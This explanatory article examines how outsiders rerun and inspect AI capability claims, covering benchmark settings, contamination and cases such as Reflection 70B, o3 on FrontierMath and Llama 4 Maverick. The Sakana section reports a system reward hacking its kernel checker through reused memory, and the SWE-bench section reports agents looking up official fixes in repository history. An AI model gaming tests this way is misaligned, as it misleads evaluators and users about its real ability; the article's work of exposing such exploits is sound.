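# Independent Reruns as a Check on AI Capability Claims

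## What a capability claim is and how outsiders check one

A capability claim is a public statement that an AI system can do something or reaches a stated score on a test. AI companies make such claims when they launch a model, typically in a blog post with a table of test scores. People outside the company often test the claims without being asked and post their results on X, Reddit, GitHub (a code-sharing site) or Hugging Face (a site where developers publish models and users discuss them). Such an unrequested check, published without peer review or a set procedure, is an informal replication. Some of these checks confirm the company's figure, while others produce a higher or lower one. Some are wrong, for instance because the checker used the wrong settings.

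### What an announcement leaves open

Suppose a company announces that its new model scores 80% on a coding test. The claim is hard to check because an outsider must settle half a dozen details before rerunning the test.

The test is probably a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives SWE-bench Verified as an example in its engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. That benchmark uses real problem reports from popular Python projects, and a solution passes only if it fixes the failing software tests without breaking any others. But a benchmark's name does not always identify which questions the model answered. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a database of roughly 102,000 published results and traced one of them, a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH",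 to the advanced portion of MATH-500, one of a family of maths tests.

A high score also means less if the model has seen the questions or answers elsewhere, a problem called contamination. This can happen during training, or during the test if the model can search the web. Some test makers guard against it with a held-out set of questions, which they keep from developers so that nobody can train a model on them.

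Outsiders also need the model the company tested, but companies often release several versions under one name, and outsiders may not get the one in the announcement. If the company has published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone with enough hardware can run that exact model for as long as they like. Otherwise outsiders pay for access through an API, an online service in which the model stays on the company's machines, and have to trust that the service runs the model the company tested.

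Software called a harness gives the model the tasks, runs its answers and scores them. Several harnesses are widely used, including lm-eval-harness, HELM and Inspect. Their output formats are incompatible, which is why the project *Every Eval Ever* (2026) was created to collect results in one format. Small decisions in this software can change a score. Anthropic mentions tasks in the benchmark Terminal-Bench that asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the scoring code looked in one particular place, so a model could write a working script and still fail.

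If the model works as an agent, running commands and editing files over many steps, it also needs a scaffold, meaning the tools, prompts and loops around it. (Anthropic calls this an "agent harness", which is easy to confuse with the other kind of harness.) The 80% is then a result for the model and scaffold together, so an outsider who runs the same model with a plainer scaffold is testing a different system.

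The number of attempts matters more than it may seem, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Testers write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.415 and three attempts, this comes to 1 − 0.585³, or about 0.80. A company that allows three tries and counts the best could report 80% for a model that solves around 41% of the tasks on its first try. This calculation assumes that all tasks are equally hard. The gap is smaller on a real test, where some tasks are easy and others are beyond the model's ability. Requiring every attempt to succeed lowers the score instead. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time passes all three runs only about 42% of the time.

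Computing time has a similar effect, since a model allowed to work on a problem for an hour tends to beat the same model cut off after a minute. Attempts, computing time, prompts and tools are all part of elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The guide also warns of overfitting, in which testers tune the set-up so closely to the test that the score overstates what the model can do. Many disputes over an outsider's lower score are about whether the company overstated its result or the outsider failed to get the best out of the model. A reader cannot tell which from the two scores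 alone.

It also matters who did the scoring. The 80% is a first-party score if the developer ran the test and a third-party score if anyone else did. Either can publish the transcripts, the full record of what the model wrote and did during the test, so that readers can see what produced the score. But a transcript can mislead. In another of Anthropic's examples, a flight-booking agent may tell the customer that the booking went through when the database holds no reservation.

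Published scores rarely come with the settings needed for a rerun, which means running the same model on the same test again. Reuel and colleagues drew up a minimal list of these settings, and 96.5% of the results in their database lacked at least one. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had published a score. The developers' entries gave none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries gave about a sixth of them. The database may miss settings mentioned deep in a company's technical documents, so these figures are better evidence of what a reader can easily find than of everything companies have disclosed.

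### Why the checking falls to outsiders

A journal's referees could ask for the missing details before publication, but most AI launches reach the public without peer review. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) write in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that the main place for showing what a model can do has moved from peer-reviewed papers to press releases and company blogs. They recorded the 231 benchmarks they found in the launch announcements of 139 models that 11 major developers released in 2025.

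Of these benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 of those appeared in a single release. For all 146, readers can't compare the advertised score with one from the other ten developers' launch posts that year. The most popular benchmark, a set of problems from the 2025 edition of an American school maths contest, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the tenth most popular in about a quarter. For 36 of the benchmarks, a developer that trained a model and reported its score had also built or helped to build the test. This doesn't prove the tests were skewed, since a company may build a benchmark because nobody else has made one for the skill in question.

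Developers can use the same benchmark to claim different capabilities. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. Others listed it under reasoning or agent skills. Developers also seemed undeterred by known faults. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions it reviewed in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the benchmark in launch announcements came after that report.

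Baack and colleagues covered a single year and left out model cards, the longer documents that companies publish alongside a launch. A benchmark that one company advertises may well appear in another's model card or on an independent ranking, so their 63.2% describes advertising rather than the share of scores that lack an outside check. The database of Reuel and colleagues comes closer to measuring that share. For 98.2% of its combinations of model and benchmark, only one party, the developer or an outsider, had reported a score. Where at least two organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. These gaps do not show that anyone misreported, because the threshold takes no account of chance variation and the organisations may have used different set-ups, but they do show that a single published score settles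 little.

Longer technical reports only partly fill this gap. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 reports on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Such reports appear without peer review. Only eight of the 40 included any third-party evaluation, and 22 took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports rather than from new runs of the rival models. (Language models coded the reports, and no human has yet checked the coding.) Official guidance is also new. In January 2026 the US standards agency NIST sought comments on draft testing practices, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opens by saying that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

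### Reproduction, replication and reanalysis

People who post checks online tend to use "reproduce" and "replicate" for nearly everything, including at least three different activities. Reproduction means checking whether the same materials give the same result. For example, an outsider might run the company's scoring code on its saved answers to see whether the score is 80%. Replication means producing new evidence, either by running the model again or by giving it new questions. Reanalysis means interpreting existing data differently, as when somebody reads published transcripts and finds that the scoring rule passed programs that do not work.

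A claim can pass one of these checks and fail another. The 80% score may reproduce from the saved answers but fail to replicate in new runs if the company saved its luckiest run. If the scoring rule accepts broken programs, it will also accept them in new runs, so the score will replicate and only a reanalysis will catch the fault.

Scholarly usage is not much more consistent. The Association for Computing Machinery calls it reproducibility when a different team gets the same result with the same set-up, and replicability when the set-up differs. It swapped the two definitions in 2020, as *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023) uses neither term as its main yardstick and prefers a scale of degrees. A third scheme, in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020),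 is based on data and tools, and under it a rerun would count as reproduction. But a model's answers vary, so a rerun yields new evidence, which is the reason to class it as replication. "Informal replication" is broader than any of these terms and covers all three activities.

### The steps of an informal check

An outsider who finds a claim surprising or useful enough to test then needs access to the model. In *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) sorted 662 discussion threads about 38 popular models on Hugging Face by topic. For general language models, the most frequent topic was permission to download the model. One user had been waiting three days for a Llama 4 model. These models had published weights, but to test a model behind an API, an outsider needs an account and must pay for each question.

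Once checkers have access, they run a test or read whatever the company has released. Users tried to reproduce a reported score in seven of the 662 threads, so this is a small part of what people do on the site. It may be more common on X or Reddit, which the sample does not cover. One user got 66.64, compared with the developer's reported 68.4. Another got 20.2 on a test of questions about pictures and asked for the script that produced the official result.

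The checker then posts the discrepancy. A gap of under two points, like the first user's, proves little by itself, because a different prompt, a different version of the harness, or chance could produce it. The developer may supply the missing prompt, point out a mistake in the check, find a mistake of its own, or say nothing. It then corrects the claim, defends it, or leaves it standing with the question open. The best-known disputes, such as the one over Reflection 70B, a 2024 model discussed in the next section, go through this exchange several times in public.

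No rule requires either side to finish. Checkers have little reason to post results that agree with the announcement, so the posted results probably lean towards discrepancies. Structured replication, a more formal arrangement covered in later sections, addresses this by requiring checkers to set the claims, the method, the number of runs and the publication rule in advance.

The checker's options depend on the claim and on what the company has released. With the weights or an API, the checker can rerun the model on the same test. If the company has published code, training data or transcripts, the checker can read them, often without running anything. A claim about a method, such as that a new training recipe makes models better at coding, calls for retraining. The checker trains one model with the recipe and one without it, keeps everything else equal, and compares the two. Other claims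 come with evidence, such as a mathematical proof or a video demonstration. The checker can go through a proof line by line, or use a proof-checking program if the proof is written in a suitable language. For a demonstration, the checker can ask for the same performance on a task that the company did not choose.

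## Running the released model on the same test

The most direct way to check a score is to rerun the test. A checker starts by writing down the claim, because companies sometimes change their figures around a launch. In September 2026 OpenAI sent journalists a draft announcement of its model Astra with a score of 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles. The published version gave 99.99%. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that a score for a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, went from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and was 83% the next day. OpenAI said that it always verifies its scores before publication and that changes between a draft and the final version are normal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, measured 99.9% for Astra in its own test under one particular set-up, which supports the published score.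 But a checker working from the draft would have compared this result with the outdated 98.6%.

The checker then downloads the weights or opens an API account and matches the company's settings as far as the announcement gives them. Matching the settings can require a lot of detail. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a page documenting the research institute's tests of models on hard maths problems, gives the full prompt, the software the model may use and the limit of a million tokens (word fragments) per problem.

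Some questions may go unanswered because the connection fails or time runs out, and the checker has to decide how to count them. When Epoch tested a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 21 of the 290 questions still had no answer after at least ten retries. Epoch counted them as wrong and reported a score of 10%. If the model had got all 21 right, it would have scored about 17%. Leaving unanswered questions out can make the score too high. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI's o3 answered only 37 of 100 puzzles at its highest reasoning setting and got 82% of those right. The puzzles it finished were probably the easier ones, so ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard.

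If the new score differs from the announced one, the checker should rule out chance and differences in set-up before alleging an error. Repeated runs show how much the score varies by chance. To test the set-up, the checker can change one setting at a time and run the test again. The checker can also run a second model through the same software, ideally one whose score nobody disputes. If that model also scores too low, the fault is probably in the software.

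### Reflection 70B

Rerunning a test works as a check only if the checker has the right model, and with Reflection 70B outsiders could never be sure that they did. On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, chief executive of the small New York startup HyperWrite, announced it on X as "the world's top open-source model". He described it as a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B further trained to look for mistakes in its own answers before giving them. The weights went up on Hugging Face, along with a chart of very high benchmark scores. VentureBeat (2024) reported the scores as Shumer gave them, and later explained that it did not have the time or resources to run its own tests.

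On 7 September Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and the services that host them, posted its result on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The published weights scored the same as the older Llama 3 70B and well below Llama 3.1 70B, the model Shumer claimed to have improved. Shumer said that something had gone wrong during the upload and that the version on his company's internal API was better. Artificial Analysis then got access to a private API. VentureBeat reports that on 8 September the testers described the results as impressive but short of those announced, and said they could not verify which model they had tested. They also asked why Shumer had not published the weights of the better version. New weights appeared on Hugging Face, but according to The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024), they also performed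 significantly worse than the private API.

By then people using the hosted API had noticed answers that seemed to come from Anthropic's Claude. They suspected that the API was passing their questions to Claude, and one X user accused Shumer of fraud. In *Report*, a thread on the model's Hugging Face page, gileneo (2024) made the same accusation, which proved hard to settle. One defender ran the published weights locally and could not reproduce any of the strange answers. Others replied that this supported the accusation, since it suggested that the weights and the API were different models.

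In the thread, a tester called Kristoph also reported a fairly careful rerun, which compared Reflection with Llama 3.1 70B on eight subjects of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Kristoph used the prompt that the Reflection team recommended and a copy of Reflection hosted by the cloud company Hyperbolic. Reflection scored within one or two points of Llama in seven subjects and three points higher in maths. Having Llama as a control makes this better evidence than a low score alone would have been, although Kristoph had to alter the question format to get usable answers from Reflection.

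Shumer apologised on 10 September, writing "I got ahead of myself when I announced this project". Sahil Chaudhary, who had supplied the benchmark scores, said the same day that they "haven't been reproducible so far". Chaudhary founded Glaive, the startup that provided the training data. Shumer had invested in Glaive but did not mention this at the launch.

In early October Chaudhary published a post-mortem, together with the weights, the training data and the code for the benchmarks. It blamed a bug in the benchmarking code, which had mishandled responses from an external API and inflated some of the scores. VentureBeat printed the old and new figures:

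| Benchmark | Announced in September | Revised in October |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.9% | 90.94% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 91% | 89.02% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 79.7% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 99.2% | 95.22% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.13% | 87.63% |

Shumer conceded that the model had not reached the scores originally reported. But the bug does not explain why the private API outperformed the published weights, or why the API's answers mentioned Claude. Chaudhary confirmed that some of the odd behaviour was real and denied using Claude. One Reddit user pointed out that Chaudhary had had a month to train a new model with the same odd behaviour, so the release of the weights could not settle this. Yuchen Jin, a co-founder of Hyperbolic, noted that at least four scores had changed, although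 Chaudhary claimed to have reproduced all but two. The revised scores were also first-party, and Shumer was still trying to reproduce them. An MMLU score of 90.94% is hard to reconcile with the result Artificial Analysis got in September, unless the weights had changed in between.

The outside reruns showed that the weights people could download in September fell short of the announced performance. They could not determine whether anyone had cheated, because outsiders cannot see what runs behind an API.

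### OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI previewed o3 and said it had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems that Epoch AI had built with OpenAI's funding. The next-best models had solved about 2%. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and two days later Epoch published its own result of about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

Chance can be ruled out with a short calculation. The standard error of a score measures how much it typically varies by chance. For a test with n questions on which the model scores p, it is

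SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Epoch's set had 290 questions, so a score of 10% has a standard error of √(0.09/290), or about 1.8 percentage points. The 15-point gap is more than eight times as large. OpenAI's score was also subject to chance, since it came from an earlier set of 180 problems, which gives a standard error of about 3.2 points at 25%. For two independent scores, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, here √(1.8² + 3.2²), or about 3.7 points. The gap is four times that. If the two systems had been equally good, a gap this large would occur less than once in ten thousand tries.

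The standard error formula overstates the role of chance when both runs use the same questions. It includes variation from which questions were chosen, but on a rerun only the model's answers can change. Suppose a model always solves half of 290 questions and never solves the rest. It will score 50% every time, although the formula gives a standard error of 2.9 points. A gap much larger than the standard error therefore rules out chance, but a gap of two or three points may still be real, and only repeated runs can show whether it is.

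The change of question set cannot explain the whole gap either, if the 290 problems include all of the original 180 except the ten that Epoch made public. The preview solved at least a quarter of the 180, or 45 problems, and the released model solved a tenth of the 290, or 29. Even if all 29 came from the original set and the released model could also solve the ten public problems, it would have solved only 39 of the original 180.

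OpenAI attributed the difference to computing time and a change of model. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, had said that o3 passed 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a great deal of computing time for each problem. After Epoch's test, Wenda Zhou, of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had since optimised the model for cost and speed. Maity (2025) quotes both in *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*.

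ARC Prize had independently tested both versions, and its results support this explanation. The December preview scored 76% on its ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and 88% with the limits on computing time lifted. The released o3 scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released version was a different model and that customers could not get the preview's level of computing time. OpenAI also said that the preview's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, which may account for part of the drop.

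A smaller model, o3-mini, had already shown a similar gap. OpenAI reported 32% on FrontierMath when the model could use Python, and Epoch measured 11%. Epoch's set-up also let models run Python, so access to Python alone does not explain the difference. The gap is more than five standard errors by the same calculation as before.

In the comments on the LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said that the announcements of o3 and o3-mini had each included two scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. Epoch's results are thus close to the lower scores that OpenAI had published. Glazer was "pretty sure" that the public had no way to get the higher level of performance from o3-mini. Glazer had also seen the transcripts of o3-mini's high-scoring run, which were extremely long and showed the model catching many of its own mistakes,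 as one would expect if the extra computing time was helping the model.

Epoch AI's own set-up may have contributed to the gap. Epoch acknowledged that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold, and in November 2025 it gave models ten times as many tokens per problem because they were increasingly running out. Most likely, the higher scores were real, but OpenAI got them from systems its customers could not use. Readers who expected the released model to score 25% were wrong, as the rerun showed.

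### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is a simpler case of a score earned by a different version from the one released. The website LMArena ranks models by the votes of visitors, who put a question to two unnamed models and choose the better answer. In April 2025 Maverick ranked second there, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, researchers reading Meta's documentation then found that the company had entered an "experimental chat version" that was "optimized for conversationality", not the version that people could download.

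Only LMArena could check the ranking, because it depends on the site's visitors and not on a fixed list of questions. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head contests with the prompts, answers and votes, and The Decoder (2025) found that the experimental model consistently gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. LMArena also entered the downloadable version, which ranked around 32nd. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* (2025) noted that this was below older models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

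Meta replied that it experiments with many versions, had optimised this one for chat, and was curious to see what developers would do with the open model. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* called the answer evasive, but noted that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the model's name. In a statement that Willison (2025) reposted, LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer and announced policy updates to keep evaluations "fair" and "reproducible".

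Visitors to the site vote for the answers they like, so much of the fall of about 30 places may have been due to style rather than capability. The rerun still showed that the original ranking did not predict how the released model would do on the site.

### Why honest reruns disagree

Two careful testers can run the same model on the same benchmark and still get different scores. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) collects 37 cases in which different testing or accounting rules gave different results. Of these, 22 concern scores and the rest costs or running times. In the best-known case, Meta's LLaMA-65B got 63.7% on MMLU with Berkeley's testing code and 48.8% with lm-eval-harness. The weights were identical, so the 14.9-point gap came from the software.

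Part of the difference came from the prompt and part from how the software extracted the model's answer. On a multiple-choice test, a harness can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D, or to the full text of each option. It can also let the model write freely and search the reply for a letter. A model may score well by one method and badly by another, for instance if it gives the right answer in a form the software does not recognise. Scores from the same two harnesses differed by 12.6 points for LLaMA-30B and by 10.5 points for Falcon-40B. The wording and layout of the prompt can have a large effect even within a single harness. For Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, the best and worst prompt templates gave scores up to 24.6 points apart.

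Masters and colleagues went looking for discrepancies, so the catalogue can't show how common such gaps are, though it gives an idea of how large they can get. The two rules applied to exactly the same output in only five of the 37 cases. In others, the testers ran the model separately, so chance may account for some of the difference.

Sampling also makes scores vary between runs. A model usually picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Even at a temperature of zero, hosted models are not fully predictable. Testers deal with this by averaging over several runs, but some report pass@k, which is higher because it counts a problem as solved if any of k tries succeeds. OpenAI reported a score of 20% for o3-mini on FrontierMath with eight tries per problem, which is not comparable with Epoch's 11%.

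The choice of hosting provider can matter as much as the harness. Many providers sell access to the same open-weight models, and an outsider without suitable hardware has to use one of these providers. In August 2025 Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on the 2025 AIME, an American school maths contest, 32 times through each of several providers. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) lists median scores of 93.3% for six of the hosts, 83.3% for Amazon, 80.0% for Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% for CompactifAI, which sells compressed models.

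The contest has only 30 questions, so Azure was four questions behind the leaders. A Microsoft employee traced the shortfall to an old version of the software that ran the model. That version ignored the reasoning effort setting, so every request ran at medium effort even when the customer had asked for high. Microsoft fixed the fault, and by 20 August Azure also scored 93.3%. An outsider who had tested the model through Azure at the start of the month could have scored it 13 points too low and accused OpenAI of exaggerating.

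Such differences persist. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 access points for the same model and found a spread of 9.5 points on the AIME questions, but only 4.8 points on a broader mix of tests. In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* rated 15 providers against a reference version of the model. They ranged from 78% of the reference score at Google Vertex to 104% at Amazon Bedrock. The figures above 100% are probably due to chance, since a host can do little to improve on the reference. Chance presumably lowers some of the other figures too, but it less easily explains a gap of 22%.

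Hosts make different technical choices that customers may not know about. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists several, including how much text the model can take in at once, what safety filters surround it, and quantization, which means storing the weights less precisely to save memory and money. Running the model on one's own machine gives more control, but results can still vary with the hardware and software. Durner ran security tests on the smaller gpt-oss-20b with two combinations of graphics card and software, and the results sometimes differed by 10 points or more.

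Even a developer's own API can vary from week to week. In a September 2025 report, which Willison discusses, Anthropic explained that three bugs had degraded Claude's answers and that its own evaluations had missed the problem. Two outsiders who tested Claude a few weeks apart might have got different scores without either making a mistake. A checker who gets a low score through a third-party host should therefore try the developer's API, if there is one, and repeat the test on another day.

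Finally, testers disagree about what to count. Two public entries on SWE-bench Verified used the same version of GPT-4o with different scaffolds, SWE-agent and Agentless, and their scores were 15.6 points apart. SWE-agent submitted no solution for 50 of the 500 tasks, while Agentless skipped only four. When Masters and colleagues scored only the solutions that each submitted, the gap shrank to 13.3 points. Readers could not work this out from the headline scores, and that seems to be normal. Masters and colleagues examined the code of 50 popular projects for testing or training models, and none reported the number of failed or skipped runs next to the main score.

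They also took saved results and changed only the scoring rule. On HumanEval and GPQA, where the model gives a single answer, scores moved by a point or less. The effects were much larger for agents. On τ-bench, which tests how well a model uses software tools to serve customers, changing the rule moved scores by 16.9 points and reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, the same entries scored 34.2% if beating the median competitor counted as a pass and 13.3% if only a gold medal did. If a rerun comes out ten points low on a single-answer test, the first things to check are the prompt, the method of extracting answers and the host, but on an agent test the scoring rule alone could explain the gap.

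## Reading the code, the training data and the transcripts

A rerun shows whether a score is repeatable, but a repeatable score can still be wrong. If the harness has a fault or the model can access the answers, everyone who follows the published procedure will get the same wrong score.

Such errors can lower a score as well as raise it. Soofi S is a German and English model that a publicly funded German consortium presented in July 2026. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model at first scored 9.8% on Minerva-500, a set of competition maths problems. The team's own harness stopped the model's output at the first blank line or after 1,024 tokens, which cut off long solutions before they reached an answer. When the team removed the blank-line rule and raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, the score rose to 79.4%.

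An outsider who had copied the original settings exactly would also have measured 9.8% for Soofi S. Running a second model as a control might not have exposed the error. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, scored 5.6% with the faulty settings and 64.0% with the corrected ones. An outsider who didn't know what Nemotron should score would have seen two weak models, with Soofi S slightly ahead.

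To find a fault like this, someone has to read the test code, the training data or the transcripts, which is possible only if the company has published them.

### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Tokyo startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models write and improve CUDA kernels. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on an Nvidia graphics chip. Sakana claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the standard versions of common operations in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) lists individual speedups from 1.24 times for a complete image-recognition model to 57 times for multiplication by a diagonal matrix. Sakana also released more than 17,000 of the kernels, so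 outsiders could examine them.

A kernel test has to check that the output is correct and measure how long the kernel takes. Sakana used tasks from KernelBench, a benchmark made by Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab. The checking code ran the PyTorch version to get the correct output, then ran the new kernel on the same input and compared the two. PyTorch's run left the correct output in a block of the chip's memory, and the software released that block without erasing it. The software could then assign the same block to the new kernel's output, with the correct numbers still in it. A kernel that calculated nothing could therefore return the right answer almost instantly.

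Users of X exposed the fault by running the new kernel first. With no correct output in memory to pick up, it failed the check. One kernel that Sakana had presented as 150 times faster than PyTorch turned out to be about three times slower. Rerunning Sakana's own test would have reproduced the 150-fold speedup, because the order of the runs was part of the test.

This could have happened without anyone at Sakana intending it. The system produces many versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest ones that pass, so a version that exploits a flaw in the check will beat every legitimate version. Developers call this reward hacking. NIST describes the same problem in reinforcement learning, where a model receives a reward for each success and can learn an unintended way to get it.

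Sakana had some warning, since before the launch it had thrown out early results in which the system reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run. Within days of the announcement, it acknowledged that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and other loopholes in the benchmark's tasks. It apologised to readers and promised to revise the paper. In the week of the launch, Clark (2025) described in the newsletter *Import AI 401* a system that had in effect "marked its own homework". David Ha, Sakana's chief executive, put the real gains "closer to the 10% to 100% level" in a Nikkei Asia interview, which Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"* summarises. A 100% gain doubles the speed, which is far below the tenfold figure at the bottom of the original range.

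In September 2025 the company published a replacement test, robust-kbench. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tries each kernel under more varied conditions and uses language models to filter out incorrect ones. It reports that the system still produces kernels that beat PyTorch in practical applications. The outsiders' discovery thus showed that the original claim was too large, but a more modest version of it survived.

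The makers of KernelBench changed their test as well. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists reused memory among several known tricks. In another, the model writes a new kernel but never calls it, and an existing library does the work. In a third, the kernel runs on one of the chip's queues while the clock measures another. The lab also suggests a way to catch some false speedups with arithmetic alone. A kernel cannot finish sooner than the chip can do the calculations or move the data:

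minimum time = max(operations ÷ peak computing speed, bytes moved ÷ peak memory speed)

Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes 2 × 4,096³ operations, or about 137 billion. An Nvidia H100 chip can do at most around 990 trillion of these per second, so the calculation takes at least 0.14 milliseconds. Moving the data takes only about 0.03 milliseconds, so the arithmetic sets the minimum time. If a kernel appears to finish in less than 0.14 milliseconds, either it has not done the work or the timing is wrong. A longer measured time may still be false.

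Some of the KernelBench tasks were themselves defective, and METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, removed 43 of them when it re-evaluated the benchmark. One kind of removed task asked for the average of a softmax, an operation that turns a list of numbers into proportions adding up to one. The average for a list of n numbers is always 1/n, so a kernel could return the right answer without using the input values. The lab repaired most of the faulty tasks, but it says that new exploits keep appearing as it closes old ones, and it strongly recommends inspecting any output with a high score.

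### Test questions in the training data

Contamination is even harder to detect by rerunning, because whatever the model learned in training affects every run. If the developer has published the training data, as the Soofi team did, outsiders can search it for test questions.

Benchmark makers often publish practice questions alongside the real test, and developers are allowed to train on those. The Soofi team had compiled a dataset of rephrased practice questions from 25 benchmarks, in English and German. Shortly after the release, people examining the dataset found that it also contained rephrased questions from the GPQA test itself, including the widely reported GPQA Diamond subset. Droste and colleagues confirmed the finding and disclosed it in a revised version of their report.

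The practice collection made up about 0.05% of the material prepared for the second stage of training, and the GPQA questions were only part of that collection. The model's GPQA score rose slowly from 32.3% to 43.4%, which looked like ordinary learning, so the scores alone gave the team little reason for suspicion. The 11-point rise does not measure the effect of the leak, because the training material at the time also included a great deal of science. Isolating that effect would require training the model again without the leaked questions.

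The team removed GPQA from the averages of every model in the comparison. Soofi S still leads the other fully open models on the recomputed figures, by 1.5 points over Olmo 3 in English and 5.9 points over Apertus in German. The team also replied, correctly, that its openness had made the discovery possible. Most developers of open-weight models publish the weights without the data, so outsiders cannot search their training sets in this way. Contamination will therefore be found mainly in models from the most open developers, whether or not those models are the most contaminated.

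Even with access to the training data, a search may miss many of the test questions in it. The usual method looks for runs of words that a training document shares with a test question. Arena, the organisation behind the LMArena rankings, showed that this method fails when the question is paraphrased or translated. A model with 13 billion parameters, small by current standards, reached 85.9% on MMLU after training on rephrased test questions. Comparing passages by meaning did not work well either, because two different questions about American history can look as similar as two versions of one question. The Soofi team has since adopted screening for shared runs of words, which may miss the kinds of questions that caused its trouble, paraphrases and machine translations.

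There is also no sharp line between a leaked question and a useful exercise. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports finding near-copies of benchmark questions in the public training data of Olmo 3. It also tests how much models gain from training on material typical of a benchmark, and calls improvement specific to that benchmark "shallow generalization." A model trained this way may never have seen the test questions, but its score will still exaggerate how well it reasons about anything else.

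Answers can reach a model through the prompt too. In June 2023 the preprint *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* claimed that GPT-4, with suitable prompting, had answered every question in a test drawn from MIT's maths, electrical engineering and computer science courses. Three MIT students, Raunak Chowdhuri, Neil Deshmukh and David Koplow, read the released questions and code. They found that some questions could not be answered because they referred to missing information, and that some prompts included worked examples nearly identical to the question being asked. GPT-4 also marked its own answers using the official solution, and when it marked one wrong, the code tried another prompt. Anyone who reran the code would also have got a near-perfect score. The authors later withdrew the preprint.

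### Finding the fix in the repository

In a SWE-bench task, the agent gets a copy of a software project from before its programmers fixed a reported bug, and has to fix the bug itself. However, the copies came with a change history that still contained changes made after the bug report, including the official fix. SWE-bench's maintainers had written code to hide this later history, but some of it remained accessible.

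In September 2025 researchers at Meta reported the problem on GitHub, with transcripts of agents that had looked up the fix. In one, the model wrote that the bug had been "already identified and fixed in later versions of pytest" and began applying the same change. The final answer in such a run is correct and passes every test, so only the transcript shows that the agent looked up the fix.

Members of the SWE-bench team replied on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. One wrote that the fault had affected only "a tiny fraction" of agents, each in very few of its runs, and that the overall picture had not changed. A reader thought the team was probably right but objected that, according to the GitHub report, only a quick preliminary search had been done and there was no automatic way to check the existing transcripts. Other team members said that they had read many transcripts and that only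 recent models seemed to behave this way. The team released a corrected version of the test environment and began work on a website where anyone could browse the transcripts.

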